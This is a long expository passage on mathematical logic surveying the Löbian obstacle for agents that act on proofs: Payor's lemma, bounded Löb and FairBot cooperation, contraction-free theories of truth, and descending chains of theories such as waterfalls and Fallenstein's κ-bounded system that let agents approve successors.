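Tarski's theorem still holds for these theories. Their language can express sums and products, so it can define the same sets of numbers as ordinary arithmetic, and the set of codes of true sentences is not among them. Willard's axioms, including the one about consistency, are true, so everything they prove is true. If they proved every instance of the truth schema for some formula, that formula would define truth, which is impossible. The syntactic form of the theorem therefore holds too.

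This separates the two results more convincingly than Feferman's axioms do, because tableaux are a natural proof method that logicians also use for other purposes. But an agent that relied on it would be seriously limited. It could not prove that every two numbers have a product, and its proof of consistency would not give it the soundness schema, which Montague's theorem still rules out.

### Which fixed points Löb's theorem needs

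One can also leave out arithmetic and ask which properties of provability matter. Lev Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov introduced *abstract provability structures* to do this. The elements of such a structure stand for sentences, ordered so that x ≤ y means that y follows from x, and two operations express "x is provable" and "x is refutable". The conditions on these operations are weak. For example, if a sentence is both provable and refutable, there is an inconsistency, and if a sentence is refutable, then it is provable that it is refutable. Beklemishev and Shamkanov showed that a single element equivalent to its own refutability, a relative of Gödel's sentence, gives a version of the second incompleteness theorem.

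Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, find that they need more for Löb's theorem. They add conjunction and a counterpart of distribution, and require a separate fixed point for each sentence φ. In ordinary notation, this is a sentence p equivalent to □(p → φ), the same kind of sentence that Ikeda's first diagonal step produces. The proof is shorter than the usual one:

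1. p ↔ □(p → φ), by the fixed point.
2. p → □p, since by line 1 p amounts to a statement of provability, and such statements are provable if true.
3. p → □φ, from 1 and 2 by distribution.
4. □φ → φ, by supposition.
5. p → φ, from 3 and 4.
6. □(p → φ), from 5 by necessitation.
7. p, from 1 and 6.
8. φ, from 5 and 7.

The relative of Gödel's sentence is a special case of these fixed points. Kumasaka and Kurahashi can derive the fixed points from that one sentence only for a restricted range of φ. The difference between having that sentence and having all the fixed points is easy to overlook in arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma supplies them all.

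They also show that Löb's theorem can hold where such fixed points are missing. Their example has three elements, a provable one ⊤, a refutable one ⊥, and an element m between them. Provability leaves every element unchanged. Refutability takes ⊤ to m and takes both m and ⊥ to ⊤, so no element is equivalent to its own refutability. A case-by-case check shows that the counterpart of Löb's theorem still holds. This cannot happen in the usual logic of provability, because Löb's theorem guarantees fixed points there for every formula in which the variable occurs only inside □.

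The example slightly favours the view that the obstacle comes from provability, because it shows that Löb's theorem does not logically require a diagonal sentence. But in this structure provability does nothing and refutability is not the provability of a negation, so the example does little to explain why the theorem holds for T.

### Payor's lemma

A result due to James Payor resembles Löb's theorem but needs no diagonal sentence. It states that if T proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T proves φ. T proves each of these lines:

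1. φ → (□φ → φ), by logic alone.
2. □φ → □(□φ → φ), from 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□φ → φ) → φ, by supposition.
4. □φ → φ, from 2 and 3.
5. □(□φ → φ), from 4 by necessitation.
6. φ, from 3 and 5.

The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither the diagonal lemma nor provable provability, so the lemma also holds for Feferman's predicate and for any Rosser predicate that satisfies distribution. But the lemma needs a stronger assumption than Löb's theorem does. Line 4 derives Löb's assumption from Payor's, and the reverse derivation is not possible in general.

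Feferman's predicate shows how Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma differ. PA proves Fef(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is what Löb's theorem would need to cause trouble. PA does not prove Payor's supposition for 0 = 1, which would amount to saying that PA has no proof of ¬Fef(0 = 1). Payor's lemma therefore cannot produce the Löbian obstacle. It is useful for showing that agents who act on proofs about each other will reach a desired result, but A1's problem starts from □φ → φ alone, and deriving φ from that requires the conditions that Payor leaves out.

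### Giving up a condition

If the obstacle depends on several conditions, a designer could perhaps choose which to drop. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) considers this option for logics of knowledge and belief, in which □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ. Provable provability then becomes *positive introspection*, the principle that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ.

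KD45, the usual logic of belief, has all three derivability conditions and includes the axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that it "crashes" if agents can form diagonal sentences. Since the agent does not believe that 0 = 1, the conditional "if the agent believes that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is trivially true. By necessitation the agent believes this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it believes that 0 = 1, a contradiction. S5, the usual logic of knowledge, also crashes. In S5 whatever an agent knows is true, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence. Jaakko Hintikka's weaker logic of knowledge crashes too, as does a system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief.

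Ahrenbach proposes two replacements, the "Reasonable" and the "Supported" Löb-safe logics. He keeps diagonal sentences because people can reason about them and because game theorists define common knowledge in a similar way, as "φ, and everybody knows this". He treats distribution and necessitation as fixed features of this family of logics, and he is unwilling to defend a notion of knowledge that allows falsehoods. That leaves positive introspection as the natural condition to drop from those behind Löb's theorem.

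People can reasonably give up this condition, since we often fail to notice what we believe. An agent whose beliefs are the theorems of T cannot, because it is a fact about T that what is provable is provably provable. Feferman's predicate shows that escaping the condition can make it impossible for any search to confirm that the agent believes something.

### Agents that search only short proofs

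Real agents don't search through all proofs. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. Only finitely many proofs are that short, so checking each one settles whether □ₖφ holds. If one of them proves φ, T proves φ, and if none does, T proves ¬□ₖφ. Either way, T proves □ₖφ → φ. So for any fixed k, T proves every instance of the soundness schema for □ₖ, and the obstacle seems to disappear.

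In a related argument, *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that the usual formula for the consistency of PA is strictly stronger than the claim that no ordinary number codes a proof of 0 = 1, because the formula also rules out proofs coded by the "infinite" elements found in some models. PA can prove, for each ordinary number separately, that it does not code such a proof.

But A1 cannot usefully prove □ₖφ → φ by carrying out A0's whole search. It needs a general argument that covers every k, and a version of Löb's theorem applies to such arguments. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) shows this for statements p(k) about a number k. Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k). Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) must grow fast enough, and under plausible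 assumptions f(k) = k does.

The proof follows the original one but also tracks proof lengths. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f but faster than the logarithm of k. One proof of fixed length establishes this equivalence for all k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, and joining two proofs adds only a constant number of characters. The step that adds the most length is proving that ψ(k) has a proof of g(k) characters when it does have one. As long as the proof of that fact stays well below f(k) characters, the supposition about p(k) applies and the argument works for all large k.

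Critch therefore assumes that the proof system is efficient. It must represent computable functions, write a number k in about log k symbols, and allow abbreviations. He also estimates that T can verify a proof with another proof only a constant factor longer, because checking a proof is mostly comparing strings. His theorem allows for longer verifying proofs, but their length affects how soon the theorem takes effect.

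Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace the estimate with a proof. They fix a particular system, PA with names for two actions, and show, without needing abbreviations, that the resources needed to verify a proof are at most a polynomial of degree 16 in its length. This bound is enough because the argument applies the step only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. Language models wrote most of the formalization in Lean, and the Lean kernel checked every theorem. About 96,000 of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines establish this bound.

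A proved bound is better than an assumed one, but this one is too weak to tell us much about practical agents. Even ignoring constant factors, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³², and no agent will search proofs of that length. The true overhead may be close to Critch's estimate, in which case the theorem would apply at far smaller values of k.

Critch's main example shows that the theorem can affect what bounded agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot reads its opponent's program and cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other once k is large enough. FairBot's program guarantees that if "FairBot cooperates with FairBot"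 has a short enough proof, then it is true, and bounded Löb uses this guarantee to show that the two copies do cooperate. This is surprising because each copy's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both proof searches to fail. Critch reports that of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked, none answered correctly without hints or gave a valid argument.

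Bounded agents can also get stuck when the conclusion depends on a search *failing*. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, but their system proves no falsehoods. So the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is then true but has no proof of k characters or fewer, much as Gödel's sentence is true but has no proof in T.

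Proving that a search of length k fails can take more than k characters. For the statement that no proof of at most n characters leads to a contradiction, Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof has at least nᵋ characters for some positive ε. Whether a proof of about n characters exists is still open. If no such proof exists, an agent with a given limit on proof length could not prove even that a successor with the same limit will find no contradiction. It could prove this only for successors that search shorter proofs, so the limit would shrink with each generation.

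## The view that a rule of logic is at fault

Ordinary provability meets all three derivability conditions, so dropping one would change what counts as a proof. The remaining possibility is that the logic is at fault. The Curry derivation and the proof of Löb's theorem both use one assumption twice. The rule that allows this is *contraction*, which lets us infer A → B from A → (A → B). If contraction is invalid, it could be the common source of the Liar, Curry's paradox and the Löbian obstacle.

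Contraction seems trivial for facts, which remain true after use, but it fails for things that people can spend. Suppose a machine sells coffee for two coins. If you put in one coin, then if you put in another, you get a coffee. It does not follow that if you put in one coin, you get a coffee. In a logic without contraction, assumptions work like coins, and you have to count how often a proof uses each one.

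### Curry and Löb side by side

Graham Priest sets out both arguments in an essay in Inference (2021), with contraction as a separate step. In the notation used so far, they run as follows:

| | Curry's paradox | Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ ↔ (Tr(⌜γ⌝) → φ), by the diagonal lemma | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Tr(⌜γ⌝) → (Tr(⌜γ⌝) → φ), from 1 by the truth schema | □ψ → (□ψ → □φ), from 1 by the three derivability conditions |
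| 3 | Tr(⌜γ⌝) → φ, from 2 by **contraction** | □ψ → □φ, from 2 by **contraction** |
| 4 | | □ψ → φ, from 3 and the supposition □φ → φ |
| 5 | γ, from 1 and 3 | ψ, from 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Tr(⌜γ⌝), from 5 by the truth schema | □ψ, from 5 by necessitation |
| 7 | φ, from 3 and 6 | φ, from 4 and 6 |

Line 2 of the Löb derivation condenses lines 2 to 5 of the earlier proof, which used the derivability conditions in place of the truth schema.

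Without contraction, both arguments stop at line 2. Two uses of "γ is true" yield φ, but γ is equivalent to the statement that one use is enough, so line 5 doesn't follow. In the same way, two uses of □ψ yield φ, and ψ requires that one should. (Both arguments also use a later line twice, in lines 5 and 7. That is harmless, because the line no longer depends on an assumption and one can simply prove it again.)

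The Liar paradox also depends on contraction. If "not" means "implies 0 = 1", the Liar sentence λ gives Tr(⌜λ⌝) → (Tr(⌜λ⌝) → 0 = 1), and contraction turns this into a proof that λ is not true. *Remarks on Primitive Regulation* (Rosko 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a system is inconsistent if it has a sentence equivalent to its own negation, two standard axioms for "if", and *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from A and A → B to B. One of the two axioms has the same effect as contraction.

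Priest uses this likeness to argue for a common remedy. If T's theorems are true, so is every instance of □φ → φ. An axiom system is supposed to capture the truths of its subject, so we should expect some system to prove every instance. In that system the proof of Löb's theorem must fail at some step, and Curry's argument, which has the same structure, presumably fails at the same step. The only candidates for that step are contraction and modus ponens.

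### How much contraction the obstacle needs

In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018) identify where the second incompleteness theorem depends on contraction. They add two requirements to the two conditions on abstract provability structures described earlier. First, a theory must be able to prove that a contradiction is refutable. Second, if y follows from x, then the provability of y must follow from the provability of x, and the refutability of x from the refutability of y. Let p be a sentence equivalent to its own refutability.

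1. If p, then p is refutable.
2. If p is refutable, then it is provable that p is refutable, and so p is provable.
3. So if p, then p is both refutable and provable, and the theory is inconsistent.
4. Suppose the theory proves its own consistency. By 3, it then refutes p.
5. It can verify this refutation, so it proves that p is refutable, which is equivalent to p. Hence it is inconsistent.

Line 3 uses p twice, once for each half of "both refutable and provable". In a logic with an ordinary "if", where refuting p means proving ¬p, this step requires contraction. But p is equivalent to a statement that something has a proof, so the step requires contraction only for statements of that kind. The same is true of Löb's theorem, where the sentence used twice is □ψ. A logic could therefore reject contraction in general and still be subject to the obstacle.

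Beklemishev and Shamkanov build a system called S to show that the theorem can fail when even this much contraction is missing. S has a version of classical logic without contraction, a symbol □ that obeys the three derivability conditions, and an operator that supplies a fixed point for every formula in which the variable occurs only inside □. They prove that using lemmas would add no new theorems to S, which makes it fairly easy to check that a sentence has no proof. S does not prove "if it is provable that S is consistent, then S is inconsistent", the version of the second theorem that a system can state about itself. Löb's theorem also fails, because S does not prove Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability.

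S is very different from arithmetic. It has no numbers or quantifiers, its □ is a symbol governed by rules rather than a formula about proofs, and its fixed points come from an axiom-like rule because S has no codes from which to construct them. It contains infinitely many Gödel sentences that are not equivalent to one another, but they differ only in the letter used for the variable. S also does not prove its own consistency, so it is not a counterexample to the second theorem in its usual form. Beklemishev and Shamkanov believed they could get such a counterexample by adding an operator that marks certain assumptions as reusable, but they had not confirmed this.

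### Truth in degrees

Dropping contraction has led to theories of truth that do contain arithmetic. The best known use a logic devised by Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a sentence can have any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If A has value a and B has value b, then ¬A has value 1 − a. A → B has value 1 if b is at least a, and otherwise 1 − a + b, so it falls short of 1 by as much as b falls short of a. These values are not probabilities, since the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts.

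The truth schema now requires that φ and "φ is true" have the same value. If the Liar sentence has the value x, then x = 1 − x, so x is ½. The Curry sentence for φ has the value (1 + b)/2, where b is the value of φ, so for "0 = 1" it is also ½. Contraction fails for such sentences because it would lead from a fully true sentence to a half-true one. If A has the value ½ and B has the value 0, then A → B has the value ½, so A → (A → B) has the value 1 − ½ + ½ = 1.

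Three truth values are not enough, and neither is any other finite number. *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency* (Bacon 2011) recounts a 1954 argument for this by Moh Shaw-Kwei. The sentence "if this is true, then if this is true, then 0 = 1" must have a value x with x = 2(1 − x), which is ⅔. With three antecedents the value must be ¾, with four it must be ⅘, and so on. No finite list of values includes all of these.

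*The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson 2000) shows that the truth schema is consistent with Peano arithmetic (PA) when sentences can take any value from 0 to 1. Clemens (2008) sketches the proof in the *Minutes* of a logic group at the University of Connecticut. The proof starts with any finite number of instances of the truth schema, for sentences ψ₁ to ψₙ, and a guess at the value of each statement "ψᵢ is true". These guesses determine the actual values of ψ₁ to ψₙ, which vary continuously with the guesses. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then implies that some set of guesses exactly matches the values it produces. Any finite number of instances can therefore hold together in the ordinary natural numbers. Since a proof can use only finitely many instances, the whole schema is consistent with PA.

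The proof depends on there being no jumps, and this also limits what the language can express. The predicate "is *fully* true", which is either true or false of each sentence, jumps from 0 to 1 when a sentence's value reaches 1. If the language had such a predicate, "This sentence is not fully true" would be false if its value were 1, and fully true if its value were anything less. Yanofsky's three-valued version of the Liar raises the same difficulty.

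### A contradiction after infinitely many steps

Although every finite part of the theory is true of the ordinary numbers, the whole theory isn't. In *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, Restall (1995) proved that the theory is ω-inconsistent and called the addition of the truth predicate "not pleasing".

Bacon's version of the argument generalizes the sentences with two, three and four antecedents to any number of antecedents. Let δ be equivalent to "for some number n, Cₙ is true", where Cₙ is the sentence "if δ, then if δ, and so on, then 0 = 1", with n antecedents. If the only numbers are the ordinary ones, δ cannot have any value. If δ has a value below 1, some Cₙ has the value 1 (for δ = 0.99, C₁₀₀ has the value 100 × 0.01 = 1), so δ should have the value 1. But if δ has the value 1, every Cₙ has the value 0, so δ should have the value 0.

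Bacon also shows how a theory can prove δ, if it treats "if φ is true, then χ is true" and "'if φ, then χ' is true" as interchangeable in proofs:

1. If δ is true, then for some n, Cₙ is true.
2. So for some n, if δ is true, then Cₙ is true.
3. So for some n, Cₙ₊₁ is true, because Cₙ₊₁ is the sentence "if δ, then Cₙ".
4. So δ.

None of these steps uses contraction. Once the theory proves δ, it can use δ any number of times, so it can also prove, for each particular n, that Cₙ is not true. The n that makes Cₙ true must therefore be one of the "infinite" elements. In effect, the contradiction in Curry's paradox would arise only after infinitely many uses of the assumption.

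Bacon blames the step from 1 to 2, which moves "for some n" to the front of the conditional, and describes two fairly strong logics that lack both this step and contraction. But he does not show that either can support a truth predicate with the ordinary numbers as its model. Intuitionistic logic, which Weaver's system uses, also lacks the step but has contraction.

Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, argue that an ω-inconsistent theory of truth defeats its own purpose. PA is meant to be about the natural numbers, and adding a truth predicate should not change what it is about. But in every model of the enlarged theory, "true" applies to some infinite element that codes no sentence. They are replying to Shunsuke Yatabe, who attributes ω-inconsistency to the truth predicate's ability to define endless objects, such as the infinite streams of data that computer scientists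 often use. Barrio and Da Re point out that other theories of truth allow such definitions and keep the ordinary numbers.

The theory becomes inconsistent if we add general axioms stating that the truth of a compound sentence depends in the usual way on the truth of its parts. We can then prove by induction that Cₙ is not true for any n, which contradicts δ. A different contraction-free theory treats "for every x, φ" as infinitely many separate copies of φ. According to *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models* (2020), it is inconsistent if this reading also covers cases where x does not occur in φ. The danger is that, with infinitely many copies of an assumption, we can use it twice without contraction.

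### Provability stays two-valued

Giving up contraction by adopting Łukasiewicz's logic does not weaken arithmetic, although the usual worry is that ordinary mathematics would suffer. Restall showed that PA, formulated in this logic, "collapses into classical Peano arithmetic". As Barrio and Da Re explain, the theory proves "A or not A" for every arithmetical formula A, so these formulas take only the values 0 and 1, for which contraction is valid. Only sentences that contain the truth predicate can have values in between.

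But □ψ is an arithmetical sentence, even when □ stands for provability in the enlarged theory, as long as a program can check the proofs. So contraction holds for □ψ, and the argument in the right-hand column of the table can be completed, while the one in the left-hand column stops at line 2. An A1 that reasons in this theory can assign ½ to the Liar, but it still can't prove □S(5, 5) → S(5, 5), because S(5, 5) is false and the theory does not prove it. The most successful use of the proposed common remedy therefore resolves the Liar and Curry's paradox but leaves the Löbian obstacle unchanged.

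To affect the Löbian obstacle, one would have to remove contraction from arithmetic itself, and from statements about provability in particular. Manighetti and Miller (2023) note in *Peano Arithmetic and μMALL* that formal arithmetic has traditionally used classical or intuitionistic logic. Both have contraction. Shamkanov has studied a version of PA in a logic without contraction, but contraction still held for statements of the form □φ, and so the second incompleteness theorem did too. Beklemishev and Shamkanov conclude that "we are still missing convincing examples" of mathematical theories with weak logics in which the theorem fails.

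This is perhaps to be expected. If a number codes a proof of ψ, a program can check it repeatedly, because checking a proof does not use it up.

Set theory has a similar history. In the 1970s Vyacheslav Grishin showed that without contraction one can consistently assume that every condition defines a set, the assumption that leads to Russell's paradox in ordinary logic. But if one adds that sets with the same members are identical, the system proves contraction. In Łukasiewicz's logic, too, every condition can define a set. Yet *On arithmetic in the Cantor-Łukasiewicz fuzzy set theory (2005)* shows that this set theory becomes inconsistent if it has natural numbers that satisfy a simple form of induction, so it must do without something mathematicians would miss.

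Priest suspects that many standard results about numbers cannot be proved without contraction, and thinks it more promising to give up modus ponens. In some logics, a sentence and its negation can both hold without everything else following. If A → B means "not A, or B", modus ponens fails in these logics, because A and "not A" can both hold when B does not. Some theories of arithmetic in such logics prove every arithmetical truth and every instance of □φ → φ. They also prove Gödel's sentence G and its negation. It is unknown whether they prove Henkin's sentence.

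This gives A1 the sentence it was missing, but A1 cannot use it, because the step from □S(x, y) to S(x, y) relies on modus ponens. For the same reason, these logics do not let A1 combine the conditionals "if A0 writes x and y, then □S(x, y)" and "if □S(x, y), then S(x, y)" into one.

### Keeping contraction

The more common response is to keep the logic, reject the truth schema and accept Löb's theorem. Priest objects that this breaks the analogy, since all instances of □φ → φ are true while, on this view, some instances of the truth schema are not. But this difference seems to be a reason to doubt the analogy. If the premises of one argument are false and those of the other are merely unprovable, it's not obvious that the two arguments should have the same remedy.

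Priest's expectation that a single system should prove its own soundness is also questionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes the usual alternative, which is to strengthen PA with statements of its soundness, as T+1 does for T. This answers his point about capturing the truths of arithmetic, but it leaves an agent with the same descending chain of theories.

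Restricting the truth schema also has drawbacks. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard proposed a theory, FS, that keeps classical logic and replaces the schema with two rules: from a proof of φ one may infer "φ is true", and from a proof of "φ is true" one may infer φ. It also has the general axioms about compound sentences that Łukasiewicz's logic can't accommodate. FS is consistent, and it proves that everything PA proves is true, so an agent that reasoned in FS could approve a successor that reasons in PA. But Barrio and Da Re point out that FS is ω-inconsistent too, and that it proves that *not* everything FS proves is true. The agent could prove of any particular theorem of FS that it is true, but it could also prove that a successor reasoning in FS is unreliable, which is worse than being unable to trust it.

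The ω-inconsistency of FS follows from McGee's theorem, mentioned earlier, which *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017) derives from Löb's. The derivation uses the predicate "remains true however many times one adds 'it is true that'", which obeys laws much like those of provability. So ω-inconsistency can't count only against those who reject contraction, and within classical logic Löb's theorem has consequences for truth as well as for proof. However, ω-inconsistency is avoidable. Barrio and Da Re cite an axiomatic version of Kripke's theory of truth that keeps both classical logic and the ordinary numbers but gives up the truth schema for some sentences.

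## Proof-based agents that get round Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem stops a theory from proving its own soundness, but one theory can still prove the soundness of another. The chain from T+1000 down to T relied on this, and it ended only because it had a lowest member. A designer who wants agents to act on proofs can try to build a chain with no lowest member, or can keep one theory for all the agents and weaken what each must prove about its successor. Both approaches work, but with drawbacks that depend on the agent's goal.

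### A chain with no last theory

MIRI's researchers gave the name "waterfall" to an infinite sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂, … in which each Wₙ consists of Peano arithmetic (PA) and the soundness schema for Wₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in W₀ could approve a successor that reasons in W₁, which could approve one that reasons in W₂, and so on without end. The definition is circular, because each theory's axioms refer to those of the next, but Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies it.

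Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let φ be the sentence "every Wₙ is inconsistent". PA can argue as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Then every Wₙ proves φ too, because it contains PA. So Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. By the soundness schema, Wₙ also proves that Wₙ₊₁ is consistent.
4. So every Wₙ is inconsistent, which is what φ states.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. Since everything PA proves is true, the theories are inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with the general result. If a program can list a sequence of theories extending PA, and PA proves *for all n at once* that each theory proves the next one consistent, the theories cannot all be consistent.

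Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's version escapes through the words "for all n at once". Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", where ZFC is the standard set theory. Wₙ now consists of PA and, for every formula A(x), the axiom

ψ(n) → for every x, if Wₙ₊₁ proves A(x), then A(x).

If ZFC is consistent, as most mathematicians believe, every ψ(n) is true, and PA can prove any particular one by a direct check of n. Wₙ can therefore still prove the whole soundness schema for Wₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove the single statement that ψ(n) holds for all n, since that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent, so line 3 fails as a statement about every n.

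The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* credits Jacob Hilton with the proof that the new theories are consistent. It begins inside ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction.
2. Then ψ(n) is false, and PA can prove that it is. The extra axioms of Wₙ add nothing, so Wₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
3. Wₙ₋₁ is therefore PA with the soundness schema for PA, Wₙ₋₂ is one level higher, and so on up to W₀. This is an ordinary finite chain, and ZFC can prove that all its members are consistent.
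4. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then W₀ is consistent. Turned round, if W₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
5. Now step outside ZFC and suppose that W₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by line 4 it proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

So W₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are consistent too, because W₀ proves everything they prove. Oddly, this proof that the repair is consistent relies on the second incompleteness theorem, which caused the agents' trouble. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the technique comes from Albert Visser.

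### What the agents believe about set theory

The repair blocks the contradiction, but the agents come to believe that ZFC is inconsistent. To see why, let Wₙ⁺ be Wₙ plus the axiom "ZFC is consistent".

1. The added axiom implies ψ(n) whatever n is, so Wₙ⁺ proves the soundness schema for Wₙ₊₁ without checking any number.
2. If Wₙ₊₁⁺ were inconsistent, Wₙ₊₁ would prove that ZFC is inconsistent. By the soundness schema that would be true, which contradicts the added axiom. So Wₙ⁺ proves that Wₙ₊₁⁺ is consistent.
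3. PA can prove line 2 for all n at once. By the argument against the first waterfall, every Wₙ⁺ is inconsistent.
4. So every Wₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

W₀ therefore proves that some ψ(n) is false, although it proves each of ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on. It is ω-inconsistent if ZFC is consistent. A better condition than ψ(n) would not help. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If the theories in any infinite sequence extend PA and each prove the next one sound, then all models of those theories contain "infinite" elements in addition to the ordinary numbers.

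For some goals this does no harm. A consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false sentence whose negation is Σ₁, because it would also prove the true negation. An A0 that reasons in W₁ will never prove S(5, 5), and an A1 that reasons in W₀ can prove line 4 of its argument about the registers, so the original example is solved. But suppose the goal is for a lamp to light up at some time, and a machine, once switched on, searches for a contradiction in ZFC and lights the lamp if it finds one. An agent that reasons in W₀ can prove that switching on the machine achieves the goal, even though the lamp will never light if ZFC is consistent.

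### Trusting only some conclusions

Each theory can instead prove less about the next. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) lets Cₙ be PA plus the single axiom "if ψ(n), then Cₙ₊₁ is consistent". A variant of Hilton's argument shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. If they are consistent, their extra axioms are true, and so is everything they prove.

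As with Feferman's predicate, Cₙ needs only consistency to prove □φ → φ when □ means provability in Cₙ₊₁ and ¬φ is Σ₁. Agents can therefore keep approving successors forever if their goal is that something never happens. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", assuming that a computation can determine whether the world has been destroyed by any given time.

Cₙ is always stronger than Cₙ₊₁, since it proves that Cₙ₊₁ is consistent. Logicians also measure a theory's strength more coarsely, by assigning it an ordinal. These ordinals can't rise along the sequence, and they can't fall for ever, because of the same property of ordinals that ended the chain of successors. So from some n onwards they are all equal, and by this measure the agents stop getting weaker.

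*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) extends this to agents that maximize a total reward in which later rewards count for less. The claim that one action earns at least as much in total as another can be restated as a claim that something never happens. Because rewards have an upper limit and later ones count for less, the rewards after a late enough time can make only a tiny difference. The claim is therefore equivalent to a statement about all finite periods, which a search through those periods would refute if it were false.

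With Łełyk and Walsh's work, we can say more precisely how far such trust can extend. The table covers sequences of theories that a program can list, in which each theory proves that all the next theory's theorems of a certain kind are true, and those theorems are in fact true.

| Kind of theorem | Example | Does such a sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| "never" (Π₁) | The world is never destroyed. | yes |
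| "at some time" (Σ₁) | The lamp lights up at some time. | yes |
| "from some time on, always" (Σ₂) | After some time, the machine never fails again. | no |
| every kind | | no |

Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved the results for Σ₁ and Σ₂ sentences, using extensions of a fragment of PA. So agents can in principle approve successors for ever, even when the lamp is their goal, without believing anything false about when it lights up. PA cannot prove for all n at once that the theories in such a sequence trust each other, so the agents need a separate proof in each generation.

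Łełyk and Walsh also consider sequences that no program can list. Some of these do reach Σ₂ sentences, depending on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. They would be useless to agents that are programs, because each agent has to compute its successor's theory. For theories that also cover sets of numbers, Walsh reports a result with Pakhomov that rules out every comparable sequence, whether or not a program can list it.

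### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein also found a way to let all the agents use the same theory. It adds to arithmetic a new symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified number. Let K be the theory that consists of PA and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

K therefore comes close to proving its own soundness, but each use of a theorem lowers κ by one. Its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, whichever of them κ stands for, by induction:

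- If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so all the new axioms hold trivially.
- Suppose all the axioms hold when κ is k. Then so do all of K's theorems. So if K proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true, which is exactly what the new axioms require when κ is k + 1.

In the register example, A1 builds A0 in one step and A0 writes two numbers in the next. Each agent acts only if it can prove that nothing goes wrong within κ steps, counting its own action as the first. A0 must therefore prove "if κ ≥ 1, then S(x, y)". A1 knows that A0 writes x and y only after proving this in K, so A1 can use the new axiom to prove "if κ ≥ 2, then S(x, y)". This is enough for A1, because A0 writes the numbers in the second step by A1's count. A0 can approve a successor in the same way, and every later agent can use the same theory and rule.

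Since K's theorems hold for every value of κ, a proof that the successor is safe for κ steps shows that it is safe for any number of steps. But only someone outside the system can draw that conclusion. If K could prove that its theorems hold for every value of κ, it would also prove □φ → φ for all sentences φ that don't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. K can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, so an agent that has proved its successor safe for κ steps can't rule out that κ is zero.

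K avoids ω-inconsistency by changing the standard an action has to meet. The new standard works for failures that show up after a definite number of steps, such as a missed deadline, but not for a goal like the lamp, where no finite delay counts as a failure.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's system approaches the problem from the other side. It allows an agent to affirm the soundness of its own theory without reservation, but in terms of a notion weaker than truth. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics that means a proof in the informal sense, not a derivation in some particular formal theory. Let Asb(φ) state that φ is assertible, where φ may itself contain Asb. The axioms are:

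1. Asb(A or B) if and only if Asb(A) or Asb(B).
2. Asb(A and B) if and only if Asb(A) and Asb(B).
3. If Asb(A(n)) for some n, then Asb(for some n, A(n)).
4. Asb(for every n, A(n)) if and only if, for every n, Asb(A(n)).
5. If Asb(A → B), then Asb(A) → Asb(B).
6. If A, then Asb(A). Weaver calls this *capture*.

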